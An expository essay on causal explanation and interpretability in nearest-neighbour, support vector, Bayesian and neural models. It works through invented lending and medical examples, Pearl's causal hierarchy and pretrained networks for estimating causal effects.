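# Causal explanation and interpretability in nearest-neighbour, support vector, Bayesian and neural models

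## Four model families and three questions about causes

A machine learning model is a function that a computer fits to past cases and then applies to new ones. A bank, for example, may fit one to old loan files and apply it to the next applicant. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand such a function, but researchers have never agreed on what counts as understanding. Molnar's textbook chapter *Interpretability* gives two definitions. One, from Tim Miller, is the degree to which a human can understand the cause of a decision. The other is the degree to which a human can consistently predict the model's result. A person can easily predict a result without understanding its cause. A clerk who has seen a model refuse every young applicant can predict the next refusal without knowing that the model has no age input and uses the length of the credit history instead.

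Miller's word "cause" is also ambiguous, since it may mean a cause inside the model or a cause in the world. How easily a person can find either depends partly on the model's family, meaning how it computes its predictions. Of the four families, nearest-neighbour models compare a new case with stored ones, support vector machines add up weighted similarities, Bayesian models calculate probabilities over named variables, and neural networks pass numbers through layers of simple arithmetic.

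We can compare the four model families on the same small invented data set. A lender has records of four past applicants, with income and debt in arbitrary units, and a fifth person, q, has just applied.

| Case | Income | Debt | Lender's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | approved |
| B | 5 | 3 | approved |
| C | 2 | 3 | refused |
| D | 1 | 1 | refused |
| q | 3 | 3 | open |

The last column records what the lender decided, not whether anybody repaid, so a model fitted to it imitates the lender. Even a perfect explanation of the model would not show whether the lender's policy was sensible. The four cases also leave a lot undecided. They fit both "approve if income exceeds 2.5" and "approve if income exceeds debt by more than 1", but the first rule approves q and the second rejects it.

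### What "why?" can ask for

Suppose that a model fitted to these records refuses q, and q asks why. On the narrowest reading, q is asking what produced this one output, and the answer depends only on q's two numbers, the fitted model and the past cases used to fit it. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) draws on philosophy, cognitive science and the social sciences to argue that why-questions need contrastive and selective answers. Here, that means explaining why the model refused q rather than approving q, and picking out a few of the many causes. Moraffah, Karami and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning*, give examples from credit applications, such as whether a protected feature like race or gender caused the rejection, and whether the system would have made the same decision if that feature had been different. Anyone with access to the model can check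 by changing the input and running the model again.

An auditor may instead want to know what structure the model has learned over all applicants, not just q. The answer has to be a general description, such as a rule, a curve or an account of what each part does, together with the range of inputs for which it holds. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, use Portuguese school records to show how much this depends on the model family. Their linear model predicts a pupil's mathematics grade as 10.46, plus 0.77 for every point by which the pupil's Portuguese grade exceeds the average. Both numbers are easy to interpret. The first is the prediction for a pupil with an average Portuguese grade, and the second is the strength of the association (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.91). They then fit a three-layer neural network to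 all the available attributes, and the mean squared error falls from 16.0 to 8.9, though some of that gain may come from the extra inputs rather than the network. The network's weights have no comparable meaning, because a large weight may raise, lower or not affect the prediction, depending on all the other weights. A description of the learned structure therefore has to cover the behaviour of the whole network.

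The remaining reading concerns what causes what in the world. The 0.77 in the school model is readable, but we can't use it to predict what would happen if a teacher marked Portuguese more generously. Nobody would expect the mathematics grades to rise as a result. This kind of question is about an intervention, which means setting a variable to a chosen value rather than observing that it has that value. In the usual notation, $P(Y \mid do(X = x))$ denotes the probabilities of $Y$ after someone sets $X$ to $x$, and $P(Y \mid X = x)$ denotes those among cases where $X$ happened to equal $x$. Judea Pearl places observation, intervention and counterfactuals on three separate levels. *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of a feature as the average outcome when someone sets the feature to one standard deviation above its mean, minus the average outcome when someone sets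 it to one standard deviation below.

They compare this quantity with a standard measure of how much a feature helps a predictor, using small artificial systems whose causal structure is known. A direct cause of the outcome scores high on both. A consequence of the outcome helps prediction a great deal, but changing it would not change the outcome. In lending, for example, a letter from a debt collector predicts default very well, but blocking such letters would not prevent any defaults. Conversely, a feature with a large causal effect gets a low predictive score if it affects the outcome only through a second feature that the predictor already has. Job training that raises income might therefore get a low predictive score in a lender's model that already includes income.

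Credit scores show how a correct answer about a model can be a poor answer about the world. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before. This raises their score without making them more able to repay. "A lower debt ratio would have raised your score" is true of the scoring model, but a lender would be wrong to read it as advice on making borrowers safer.

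Writers on the subject often confuse these questions, and inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. *Learning from learning machines* (2021) reserves "explainability" for the mechanics of the model and "interpretability" for what the model reveals about the world, while many other authors treat the two words as synonyms. Vilone and Longo (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, list four reasons for explaining a model: to justify its decisions, to control it, to improve it and to discover something new. The questions are easiest to confuse when the goal is discovery. Vilone and Longo also note that models built from data exploit associations and cannot guarantee that any of them is causal.

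Karimi (2026), in *Position*, sorts requests for explanation in much the same way, into questions about data, about the model and about a decision. "Why are most successful applicants male?" is about the world behind the data, a question about feature weights is about the model, and "How can I change my loan rejection?" is about a decision. He argues that all of them are causal questions and that the true structural causal model would answer them all. Such a model lists the variables, gives an equation for how each depends on its direct causes, and assigns probabilities to background factors. His proof that this is sufficient is short, because he defines a correct answer as whatever the true causal model implies. The engineers of a trained network have such a model of it, since the program is a complete set of equations that they can read and alter, even if there are far too many for a person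 to take in. Nobody has the equations for q's finances, so somebody has to supply them from experiments or assumptions.

### How each family computes a prediction

Below, $x$ is the new case, $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$ are the past cases, and $y_i$ is $+1$ if case $i$ was approved and $-1$ if it was refused.

A nearest-neighbour model stores the past cases and does nothing more until a new one arrives. It then computes the distance from the new case to each stored one, selects the $k$ closest and takes a majority vote:

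$$\hat{y}(x) = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_{i \in N_k(x)} y_i\Big),$$

where $N_k(x)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest cases and an odd $k$ avoids ties. If the output is a quantity and not a class, an average replaces the vote. Somebody has to choose $k$ and the distance measure, and both choices matter: recording debt in pounds while income stays in thousands can change which cases count as near. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, remark on the resemblance to people who decide from experience of similar cases.

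Support vector machines also compare the new case with past ones, but they weight the comparisons. A function $K$, the kernel, scores how similar two inputs are. Training finds a weight $\alpha_i \geq 0$ for each past case and an offset $b$, and the prediction is the sign of the weighted sum:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i y_i K(x_i, x) + b\Big).$$

Training chooses the weights that leave the widest margin between the two classes, with some allowance for cases on the wrong side. Many of the weights are usually zero, and the cases with non-zero weights are the support vectors that give the family its name. A kernel that multiplies the two inputs feature by feature and adds the results gives a straight boundary between approvals and refusals. A kernel whose value decreases as the inputs get further apart can give a curved boundary.

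A Bayesian model calculates with probabilities. Its usual form is the Bayesian network, a graph of named variables in which each variable $v_j$ has a table of probabilities that depend on its parents, the variables with arrows into it. Multiplying the table entries gives the probability of any combination of values, and Bayes' rule then gives the probability of an outcome $y$ for the observed features $x$:

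$$P(v_1, \dots, v_m) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} P(v_j \mid \mathrm{parents}(v_j)), \qquad P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid y)\,P(y)}{\sum_{y'} P(x \mid y')\,P(y')}.$$

A Bayesian model predicts the more probable outcome. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues give the example of a network of diseases and symptoms, from which a doctor can compute the probability of each disease given certain symptoms. The arrows in the network need not represent causes, although they look causal. With one disease and one symptom, an arrow in either direction can represent the same probabilities.

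In a neural network the input passes through layers. Each layer multiplies what it receives by a matrix of weights $W$, adds a vector $b$, and applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The three-layer network for the school grades has the form

$$\hat{m}(x) = \sigma_3(W_3\,\sigma_2(W_2\,\sigma_1(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2) + b_3).$$

Without the nonlinear functions between them, the layers would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication. Training gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the past cases. After training, prediction uses only the weights, whereas a nearest-neighbour model needs every stored case and a support vector machine needs its support vectors.

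### Kinds of explanation

It is easy to intervene on a model by overwriting q's debt of 3 with a 2 and running the model again. Reducing q's debt in the world may also change other facts about q. If q pays off a unit of debt by selling a delivery van, q's income may fall too, and the model will then receive a pair of numbers that the intervention did not test.

A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would change the model's output. For a model $f$ and a distance $d$, it is the solution of

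$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq f(x).$$

"Counterfactual" has a more demanding sense in causal inference, where it means what would have happened to the same person if some variable had been different but their unobserved circumstances had not. Karimi explains that to compute it, an analyst infers those circumstances from what did happen, changes the variable and recalculates the outcome. This requires a causal model of the person's situation, whereas the minimisation above requires only $f$.

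A sufficient reason is a set of input features whose values fix the output whatever the other features are, whereas a counterfactual explanation gives a change that would alter the output. An income of 3 would be a sufficient reason for refusing q if the model refused everyone with that income, whatever their debt. Whether a set of features qualifies depends on which values the other features are allowed to take. Joseph Halpern's related definition of explanation makes this range explicit, since an explanation holds relative to a chosen set of contexts. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (2025) applies his definition to classifiers by treating them as causal models with two levels, in which the inputs determine the output and do not influence one another. The paper concedes that this independence may fail for tabular data, the kind used in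 the income and debt example, and that this may lead to inaccurate results.

Training-case explanations account for an output in terms of the past cases that produced it. The direct test is to delete one past case, retrain the model and compare the outputs. Moraffah and colleagues note that this can take an extremely large amount of computation, and describe influence functions, which estimate the difference without retraining. A looser practice is to show the user similar past cases. Lipton describes doing this for a neural network by comparing the internal numbers that different cases produce, and likens it to a doctor referring to case studies. In a nearest-neighbour model, the similar cases are the ones that vote, so the two practices largely pick out the same cases. In a network, a case may be similar to q but have had little effect on q's output.

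Feature attribution is probably the most familiar form of explanation. It gives each input feature a score meant to measure its contribution to the output. SHAP averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features. LIME fits a simple linear model around the case being explained and uses its coefficients as the scores. A simple model that imitates a complex one in this way is called a surrogate model. Both methods are post hoc, meaning that a separate procedure produces the explanation after training. From such a score, q may learn that debt counted heavily against the application, but not how far the debt would have to fall to change the decision.

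Any of these explanations can be faithful or unfaithful. A faithful explanation describes what produced the output, whether or not it sounds plausible. Lipton gives an example of how an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Researchers trained one model to choose actions and a second to explain the strategy in words, using explanations from human players as training data for the second. This training does not ensure that the second model's explanations match the computation behind the first model's actions.

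### Three senses of transparency

Transparency is how far a person can follow a model's computation without a separate explanation method. Lipton divides it into three properties. A model is simulatable if a person can use the input and parameters to work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether someone can prove that it converges to a unique solution.

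The four families rank differently on each. Simulatability depends more on a model's size than on its family. With four past cases and two features, a patient person could work through any of the formulas above, including a very small network, and Lipton observes that a compact neural network may be easier to follow than a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules. At realistic sizes, the nearest-neighbour vote is still trivial to count, but finding the neighbours requires a search through every stored case. A person could manage a Bayesian network with a handful of variables, but not a support vector machine with hundreds of support vectors, let alone a large neural network.

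Bayesian networks are arguably the most decomposable of the four, because every table concerns named variables. The parts of a nearest-neighbour model are past cases, which people can read if the features and the distance measure make sense to them. Support vector machines also keep some past cases, but the weights they attach to them have no everyday meaning. Neural networks are the least decomposable when judged by individual weights, which leaves open whether groups of weights form readable circuits. Even readable parts can mislead. Lipton notes that a linear model may associate flu vaccination with higher or lower flu risk, depending on whether its features include old age, infancy and immune deficiency. He also points out that linear models often need heavily engineered features to match networks that work from nearly raw data, so a network's inputs can be easier to understand.

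The order of the families changes again when they are ranked by their training procedures. Training a nearest-neighbour model means storing the data. The standard training problem for a support vector machine has a single best value, which known algorithms reach. A Bayesian network with a fixed graph and complete records needs little more than counting, although finding the graph from data is much harder. Lipton wrote in 2016 that nobody could guarantee in advance that training a deep network would work on a new problem, and *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) adds that deep models have no unique solution.

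Support vector machines therefore rank low on two of Lipton's senses and high on the third, which may be why surveys disagree about them. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues mark them as failing all three, alongside neural networks, while nearest-neighbour and Bayesian models can satisfy each sense if they are simple enough. *Explainable AI* (2021) lists support vector machines among the transparent methods, with the Bayesian classifier and k-nearest neighbours. The surveys disagree partly because the meaning of the third sense, algorithmic transparency, has shifted. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues take it to concern the process from input to output, and they treat the senses as nested, so that any model a person can simulate also has the other two properties. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) likewise illustrates it with a clear procedure, finding the most similar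 case and copying its class. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), it means that the mathematical path from input to output can be fully inspected. A support vector machine easily meets that definition, but strictly so does any neural network whose weights are public, so the definition does little to distinguish the families. Lipton's original sense does distinguish them, and under it, marking support vector machines as failing all three senses looks wrong.

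### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Lipton holds that researchers can show transparency directly, whereas anyone who offers a post hoc explanation should state an objective and give evidence that the explanation meets it. One kind of evidence is a proof, which covers every model that satisfies its assumptions. For example, in any nearest-neighbour model, the vote on q stays the same if q's $k$ nearest cases and their labels stay the same. But a proof about a model family cannot establish that a particular bank's records meet the assumptions, or that a loan officer will understand the result.

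Researchers have more control in experiments on models than in most other areas of science, because they can overwrite any number in the computation and run it again. The results hold for the model and inputs tested, and wider claims require repeating the experiment on others. Many of these experiments also rely on a proxy for what researchers want to measure. *Interpretability and Explainability* (Marcinkevičs and Vogt, 2020) describes one that masks the parts of an image that an attribution method ranked as important and records how far the model's accuracy drops. This test is inexpensive and needs no human subjects, but it relies on the assumption that a larger drop means a better explanation.

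Testing whether explanations help people requires experiments with people. Following a classification by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, Marcinkevičs and Vogt separate simplified tasks, such as asking workers from an online labour market to pick the best text classifier from its explanations, from trials in which experts do their real work. They consider the expert trials arguably the strongest evidence of success, if researchers run them properly. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a discouraging study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, whose accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they used a biased AI system that came with explanations. That figure combines the effects of the bias and the explanations, so it is better evidence that the explanations failed to protect the clinicians than that they caused the harm. It also doesn't show whether the explanations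 were faithful, because people can ignore an accurate explanation or believe an invented one.

Case records come from models on real data, with the complications that an experimenter would remove, and they can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. Lipton describes a model for predicting death from pneumonia that assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The association was real, and it arose because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthmatic patients would have lost the treatment that made their risk look low. Such a record can show that a model contains a pattern, but explaining the pattern requires knowledge from outside the model, because patients with asthma also tended to get the extra care.

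## What data can and cannot prove about causes in the world

With more of the same pneumonia records, a hospital could have measured the link between asthma and survival more precisely, but it still wouldn't have learned how asthmatic patients fare without the extra care. *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* (Pearl, 2019) explains this kind of failure by sorting questions into three levels. Questions about association, such as how much more likely customers are to buy floss after buying toothpaste, can be answered with conditional probabilities. Questions about intervention concern the effects of an action, such as how doubling a price would change sales. Counterfactual questions ask what would have happened in a case whose actual outcome is already known. A model that can answer questions at one level can also answer those below it, but not those above.

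*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) presents an invented medical example in which the three levels give very different answers. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Of these, 95% develop high blood pressure, and nobody else does. Doctors give a drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and to 10% of the others. On the drug, every resistant patient survives and every other patient dies. Without it, 70% of the resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

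In the records, 74% of the patients who took the drug survived, against 32% of those who did not. But only 25% would survive if everyone were given the drug, and 40% would if no one were. The drug looks good in the records because doctors mostly give it to the patients who can benefit. The counterfactual question is how many of the untreated patients who died would have survived on the drug, and the answer is only about 2%.

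### The causal hierarchy theorem

We can calculate all of those figures because we know the equations. An analyst usually has only data, and the causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim and colleagues prove, limits what they can infer about one level from data at the level below. For almost every structural causal model, another model matches it on everything at the lower level but differs on something at the higher one. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions between association and intervention, but there are a few between intervention and counterfactuals, such as when $Y$ always copies $X$.

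The theorem assumes finitely many observed variables, each with finitely many values, and no causal loops. It allows hidden common causes and equations of any form. It also assumes that the analyst has ruled out no model in advance, so it does not settle what an analyst can infer after making assumptions. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) proves a related result for infinitely many variables. The paper also shows that no statistical test can verify assumptions strong enough to justify causal conclusions.

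Two binary variables are enough to see the problem. Suppose that a bank records whether each borrower has a savings account ($X = 1$) and whether the borrower repays on time ($Y = 1$), with these joint probabilities:

| | $Y = 0$ | $Y = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X = 0$ | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| $X = 1$ | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Perhaps having an account helps people to repay, so that the arrow runs from $X$ to $Y$. Or perhaps the bank offers accounts to people who repay, and the arrow runs from $Y$ to $X$. Each graph comes with its own way of multiplying out the joint probability, and both fit the table exactly:

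$$P(X{=}1)\,P(Y{=}1 \mid X{=}1) = 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4, \qquad P(Y{=}1)\,P(X{=}1 \mid Y{=}1) = 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4.$$

The other three cells work out in the same way. Now suppose that the bank opens an account for everybody. If the arrow runs from $X$ to $Y$ and there is no hidden common cause, setting $X$ has the same effect on $Y$ as observing it. If the arrow runs from $Y$ to $X$, setting $X$ does nothing to $Y$:

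$$X \to Y:\; P(Y{=}1 \mid do(X{=}1)) = P(Y{=}1 \mid X{=}1) = 0.8,$$
$$Y \to X:\; P(Y{=}1 \mid do(X{=}1)) = P(Y{=}1) = 0.5.$$

Data on millions more borrowers in the same proportions would not help the bank choose between 0.8 and 0.5. If hidden common causes are also possible, the share who would repay if everyone had an account could be anything from 0.4 to 0.9. Borrowers who already have an account and repay make up 0.4 of the total, and they would still repay. The half without accounts could add anything from 0 to 0.5, depending on how many of them would repay once they had one.

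The bank could find out by giving accounts to borrowers at random. But even a perfect experiment can fail to explain an individual outcome, as Bareinboim and colleagues show with another pair of models. In one, a treatment has no effect and half of all patients recover. In the other, half the patients recover only if treated and the other half only if untreated. In a randomised trial under either model, 50% of both the treated and untreated groups would recover. A patient who took the treatment and died would have died anyway in the first model, but would have survived without it in the second.

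### Why the limit holds for all four families

A training algorithm fits a model to a set of records. If two causal structures imply the same joint probabilities, any particular set of records is equally likely under both, and so is any particular fitted model. A procedure for reading a causal effect off the fitted model is therefore equally likely to give any particular answer under both structures, so it cannot be reliable under both if the true effects differ. This holds however the model computes its predictions. Pearl makes a similar point about deep learning, where methods for preventing overfitting still optimise a property of the observed data.

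On the savings data, a nearest-neighbour model would estimate that about 80% of account holders repay, and a neural network trained to output probabilities would approach the same figure. A support vector machine would put account holders in the "repays" class. These predictions are all good, but none of them is evidence for either direction of the causal arrow.

The arrows of an ordinary Bayesian network don't establish causal direction either, as Bareinboim and colleagues point out. In a *causal* Bayesian network, setting a variable's parents to particular values must also have the same effect on it as observing them at those values, and once its parents are fixed, intervening on other variables must not affect it. The savings data are compatible with these conditions whichever way the arrow points, so an analyst needs something other than these data to determine the direction.

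*The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) proves that structural causal models built from neural networks are expressive enough to match any structural causal model on all three levels. It also shows that the hierarchy theorem still applies to these networks, so one that matches the observations may still predict the effects of interventions incorrectly.

### Assumptions that let data answer causal questions

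The usual way past the limit is to assume that the records include every important common cause. Let $Z$ stand for the other recorded features. The analyst compares cases with the same $Z$ and then averages over the whole population:

$$P(Y \mid do(X = x)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X = x, Z = z)\,P(Z = z).$$

In the drug example, $Z$ is high blood pressure, which 23.75% of patients have. Among patients who take the drug, all of those with high blood pressure survive, but only about 1.6% of those with normal blood pressure do. The weighted average, $0.2375 \times 1 + 0.7625 \times 0.0164 = 0.25$, is the correct survival rate if everybody takes the drug. The same calculation for untreated patients gives 0.40. Adjusting for blood pressure therefore shows that the drug is harmful, even though it looked beneficial in the same records before the adjustment.

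Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, set out the conditions for this to work. Write $Y_x$ for the outcome that a case would have if someone set its treatment to $x$. The two main conditions are

$$Y_x \perp X \mid Z \quad \text{(no hidden confounder)}, \qquad P(X = x \mid Z = z) > 0 \quad \text{(overlap)},$$

for every treatment $x$ and every group $z$. The first means that among cases with the same recorded features, who gets the treatment is unrelated to how they would respond to it. The second means that every kind of case sometimes gets each treatment. If doctors always gave the drug to patients with high blood pressure, nobody could learn from the records how such patients fare without it. Stith and colleagues add that one case's treatment must not affect another's outcome, and that the treatment must not have hidden versions with different effects.

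Analysts can check the data for poor overlap, but they can't test for hidden confounders in the same way. Pearl explains why using a graph in which $Z$ affects both $X$ and $Y$, and $X$ affects $Y$. Because an arrow connects every pair of variables, the graph is consistent with any pattern in the data, and the estimate depends entirely on whether the graph is right.

With other assumptions, data can sometimes show the direction of a causal arrow. Pearl describes a method for linear models with non-normal noise. The effect combines its cause with new noise, so its distribution tends to be closer to normal than the cause's, and comparing the two distributions can show which variable is the cause. The method can't help with the savings accounts because both variables there are binary, and it needs a linear relation with non-normal noise.

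### Estimating effects with each family

Once an analyst accepts the conditions, any method that predicts well can help to estimate an effect. One common recipe uses two fitted models: $\hat\mu_x(z)$ predicts the outcome under treatment $x$, and $\hat\pi(z)$ predicts the probability of getting the treatment. With $x_i = 1$ for treated cases and 0 for the rest, the estimated average effect is

$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \left[\hat\mu_1(z_i) - \hat\mu_0(z_i) + \frac{x_i - \hat\pi(z_i)}{\hat\pi(z_i)\,(1 - \hat\pi(z_i))}\,\big(y_i - \hat\mu_{x_i}(z_i)\big)\right].$$

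The difference between the first two terms is the predicted effect for case $i$, and the last term corrects for errors in the outcome model. When overlap is poor, $\hat\pi$ is close to 0 or 1 for some cases, and dividing by a tiny number makes the estimate unstable.

Nearest-neighbour matching is a simpler method that pairs each case with the most similar case that got the other treatment and compares their outcomes. We can use it on the lender's four past cases to estimate whether raising an applicant's debt from 1 to 3 changes the decision. Matching on income pairs A with B, both approved, and C with D, both refused, so the estimated effect is zero. That is correct if the lender approves every applicant with an income above 2.5. If the lender instead requires income to exceed debt by more than 1, A would be refused with a debt of 3 and the other three decisions would stay the same, so the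 true average effect is minus one quarter. Matching misses this effect because no past case has A's income and a debt of 3, so it compares A with B, who earns more.

The best-known Bayesian method for estimating causal effects is probably Bayesian additive regression trees, which predict the outcome by adding up many small decision trees. A prior keeps each tree's contribution small. The analyst predicts every case with and without the treatment and averages the differences. Repeating this for many plausible sets of trees gives a range for the effect as well as a single estimate. But if the prior shrinks a confounder's influence too much, the estimated treatment effect includes some of that influence. In *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues (2026) note that this bias affects flexible Bayesian models in general. One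 remedy they mention is to give the outcome model the estimated probability of treatment as an extra input.

Neural estimators use neural networks to make the same predictions. *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) groups them with regression trees as prediction methods that researchers have adapted to causal work. Pearl also sees a role for deep learning here because he thinks it excels at estimating statistical relationships from sparse data. The causal assumptions determine which relationship to estimate, and the network then estimates it.

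Support vector machines can fill the same roles. If an analyst trains one to separate treated from untreated cases, the standard training problem gives the two groups equal total weight, and those weights can balance the groups before outcomes are compared. Analysts seem to rarely use them this way. Stith and colleagues' benchmark of effect estimators uses an automatic search to choose component models from a list that includes boosted trees, random forests, nearest neighbours and logistic regression, but not support vector machines. Kernels are more common in Bayesian work, where Melnychuk and colleagues list Gaussian processes among the usual choices.

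### Networks pretrained to estimate effects

All the estimators described so far need fitting to each new data set. Since 2025, researchers have built networks that skip this step. The developers write a program that generates random structural causal models. For each model, the program simulates an observational data set and calculates the true effect of an intervention. The network receives only the observational data and learns to predict the effect. After training on many such examples, it can estimate an effect from a real data set without further training.

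The first three of these networks differ in which simulated worlds they train on. CausalPFN trains only on worlds that satisfy the no-hidden-confounder and overlap conditions. Do-PFN also trains on worlds in which the data do not determine the effect, so that it can learn to output more uncertainty there. CausalFM has separate versions for different sets of assumptions. All three networks are small by current standards, with 20 million, 7.3 million and 2.7 million parameters respectively.

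*Do-PFN* (2025) reports tests in six case studies with more than 1,000 synthetic data sets. The network was competitive with methods that were given the true causal graph, and it did significantly better than common estimators of causal effects. But since its training data were synthetic too, these tests don't show how well it performs on real data.

The benchmark by Stith and colleagues is a little closer to practice. They used two data sets from a well-known job-training study, with 16,177 and 2,675 people, and ran each test on 10 simulated versions. The people's characteristics came from the study, but a fitted generative model produced the outcomes, so the true effects were known. Stith and colleagues allowed 900 seconds to tune each component of the conventional estimators and did not tune the pretrained networks. They report that the pretrained networks matched or outperformed the leading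 conventional methods, and that CausalPFN outperformed Do-PFN. This is good evidence that the networks estimate well when the assumptions hold. The benchmark can't test how well they estimate with hidden confounders, because the simulated outcomes depend only on recorded characteristics.

The hierarchy theorem also applies to pretrained models. Stith and colleagues cite a proof that CausalPFN's estimates converge to the true values, as data accumulate, if and only if the data determine the effect within the set of worlds that the developers chose to simulate. A conventional analyst has to state the assumptions for each problem, but CausalPFN's assumptions are built into its training program, where a user may never look at them.

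The choice of simulated worlds can cause problems even when the conditions hold. Melnychuk and colleagues found that existing networks can be implicitly biased towards very little confounding, and that more data do not fully correct this. Their test is stricter than convergence because it also requires a network's stated uncertainty to match that of the best conventional estimators in large samples. They propose a correction that uses the error term from the formula above and does not require full retraining. In their experiments, it brought the networks' uncertainty into line with that of those estimators. Vahid Balazadeh, who led the work on CausalPFN, is a co-author of this criticism.

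These networks also do little to make causes easier to understand. *DCD-PFN* (2026) describes Do-PFN and CausalFM as black-box approximations of the results of interventions, and argues that using such networks to recover the causal graph remains largely unexplored. A user may get an accurate estimate of a treatment's effect without learning how the treatment produces it.

### Can a learner without a causal model explain?

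Pearl concludes from the three levels that systems learning only associations cannot reason about new actions, experiments or causal explanations. He grants that these limits do not apply to prediction, diagnosis or recognition. Pearl (2021), in *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research*, adds that people organise what they know in terms of cause and effect, so any system that serves them must express its conclusions in those terms. He recommends combining data with human-made models of how the data arose.

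This claim is strongest for explanations of the world. Moraffah and colleagues repeat it in a survey about explaining models, but the hierarchy theorem is no obstacle to explaining a model, because the program already contains all the equations. If the program uses no randomness, there are also no unknown background factors, and rerunning it on a changed input gives the exact counterfactual for that output.

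Another reply is that many learners do more than observe. Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions, at the level of intervention. Pearl himself says that children learn the effects of interventions through play. A lending system that sometimes varied its credit limits at random could learn the effect of a higher limit from the resulting experimental data. It would still have no direct evidence about actions it had never tried, and it couldn't tell from the experiment alone whether a particular defaulter would have repaid with a lower limit.

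The hierarchy theorem concerns what follows from the joint probabilities of a fixed set of variables. A language model trained on medical articles also takes in reports of randomised trials and statements about mechanisms, which contain information from the higher levels of the hierarchy. The theorem therefore doesn't prevent such a model from answering correctly that a drug is harmful, even if the model has never run an experiment. But if its sources present an association as an effect, the model may well repeat the mistake. Pearl would probably add that having causal knowledge in the training data is not enough, since he argues that the form in which a system stores knowledge matters as much as its origin.

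Pearl and the machine learning researcher Yoshua Bengio have debated whether causal reasoning is just another built-in preference that helps a learner generalise, or whether machine learning should supplement causal inference. Pearl takes the second view. He compares discovering causal structure to finding a needle in a haystack, which is probably impossible for anyone who has never seen a needle.

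Learners that cope with change may be a partial exception, because success can require causal knowledge. Pearl argues that robustness to changing conditions, in its broadest form, requires a causal model of the environment. The savings example shows why. Suppose an agent has to state the probability that a borrower will repay after the bank has opened an account for them. The best answer is 0.8 if accounts help people to repay and 0.5 if the arrow runs the other way. An agent that reliably gives the right answer in both cases must have information that distinguishes them, and we could work out the direction of the arrow from its answers. The original table can't provide that information, so it must have come from experiments, other sources or the agent's designers. How much causal knowledge an agent needs also depends on which changes it faces. If the bank never intervenes, an agent can keep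 answering 0.8 for account holders in either case without knowing which way the arrow runs.

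## What can be proved about nearest-neighbour explanations

The limits on causal inference concern the world outside a model. Questions about the model itself are easier, and with a nearest-neighbour model we can identify exactly which past cases produced an output. On the loan data, the squared distances from q are 1 to C, 4 to B, 5 to A and 8 to D, so a model with $k = 1$ copies C's decision and refuses q. Deleting A, B or D would not change this output, but deleting C would make B the nearest case, and the model would approve q.

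In a nearest-neighbour model, testing the effect of deleting a case requires only removing its row and repeating the vote, with no retraining. Cases outside the $k$ nearest can't affect the vote, so a bank with a million files could explain a refusal by listing the $k$ files used in the vote.

With $k = 3$, the voters are C, B and A, and the model approves q by two votes to one. Deleting either A or B brings in D, which votes to refuse, and so reverses the approval. But if all three nearest cases agree, no single deletion can reverse the output. The deletion test then finds no case responsible, even though the three together determine the output.

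Counterfactual explanations are also easy to find in this example. C and B have the same debt as q, and the midpoint of their incomes is 3.5, so the nearest counterfactual for the one-neighbour model is an income just above 3.5. Reducing q's debt to just under 2 would also work, because A would become the nearest case, but that is a larger change. The figure of 3.5 is correct for the model, but it depends only on where B and C happen to lie, so we can learn little about the lender from it. Two simple rules fit the lender's records, and q already qualifies under one but needs an income above 4 under the other.

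### The distance measure is part of the model

All of these answers assume that a unit of income counts as much as a unit of debt. Take another applicant with an income of 3.2 and a debt of 2.8, and suppose that the bank stretches the income axis threefold, as it would by recording income in a unit one third the size. The squared distances to C and A change as follows:

$$\text{before:}\quad C:\ 1.2^2 + 0.2^2 = 1.48, \qquad A:\ 0.8^2 + 1.8^2 = 3.88,$$
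$$\text{after:}\quad C:\ 9 \times 1.2^2 + 0.2^2 = 13.0, \qquad A:\ 9 \times 0.8^2 + 1.8^2 = 9.0.$$

The nearest case changes from C to A, and the refusal becomes an approval, although the applicant hasn't changed. The explanation "We refused you because you resemble C" is true only for some choices of scale, and a list of neighbours doesn't show which scale was used.

Stretching the income axis does not change the original applicant q's nearest case, or the bank's decision, because C and A both differ from q by one unit of income and C also has the same debt as q. But it does change the counterfactual, and therefore the bank's advice to q. After the threefold stretch, an income just above 3.11 with the same debt is enough for approval.

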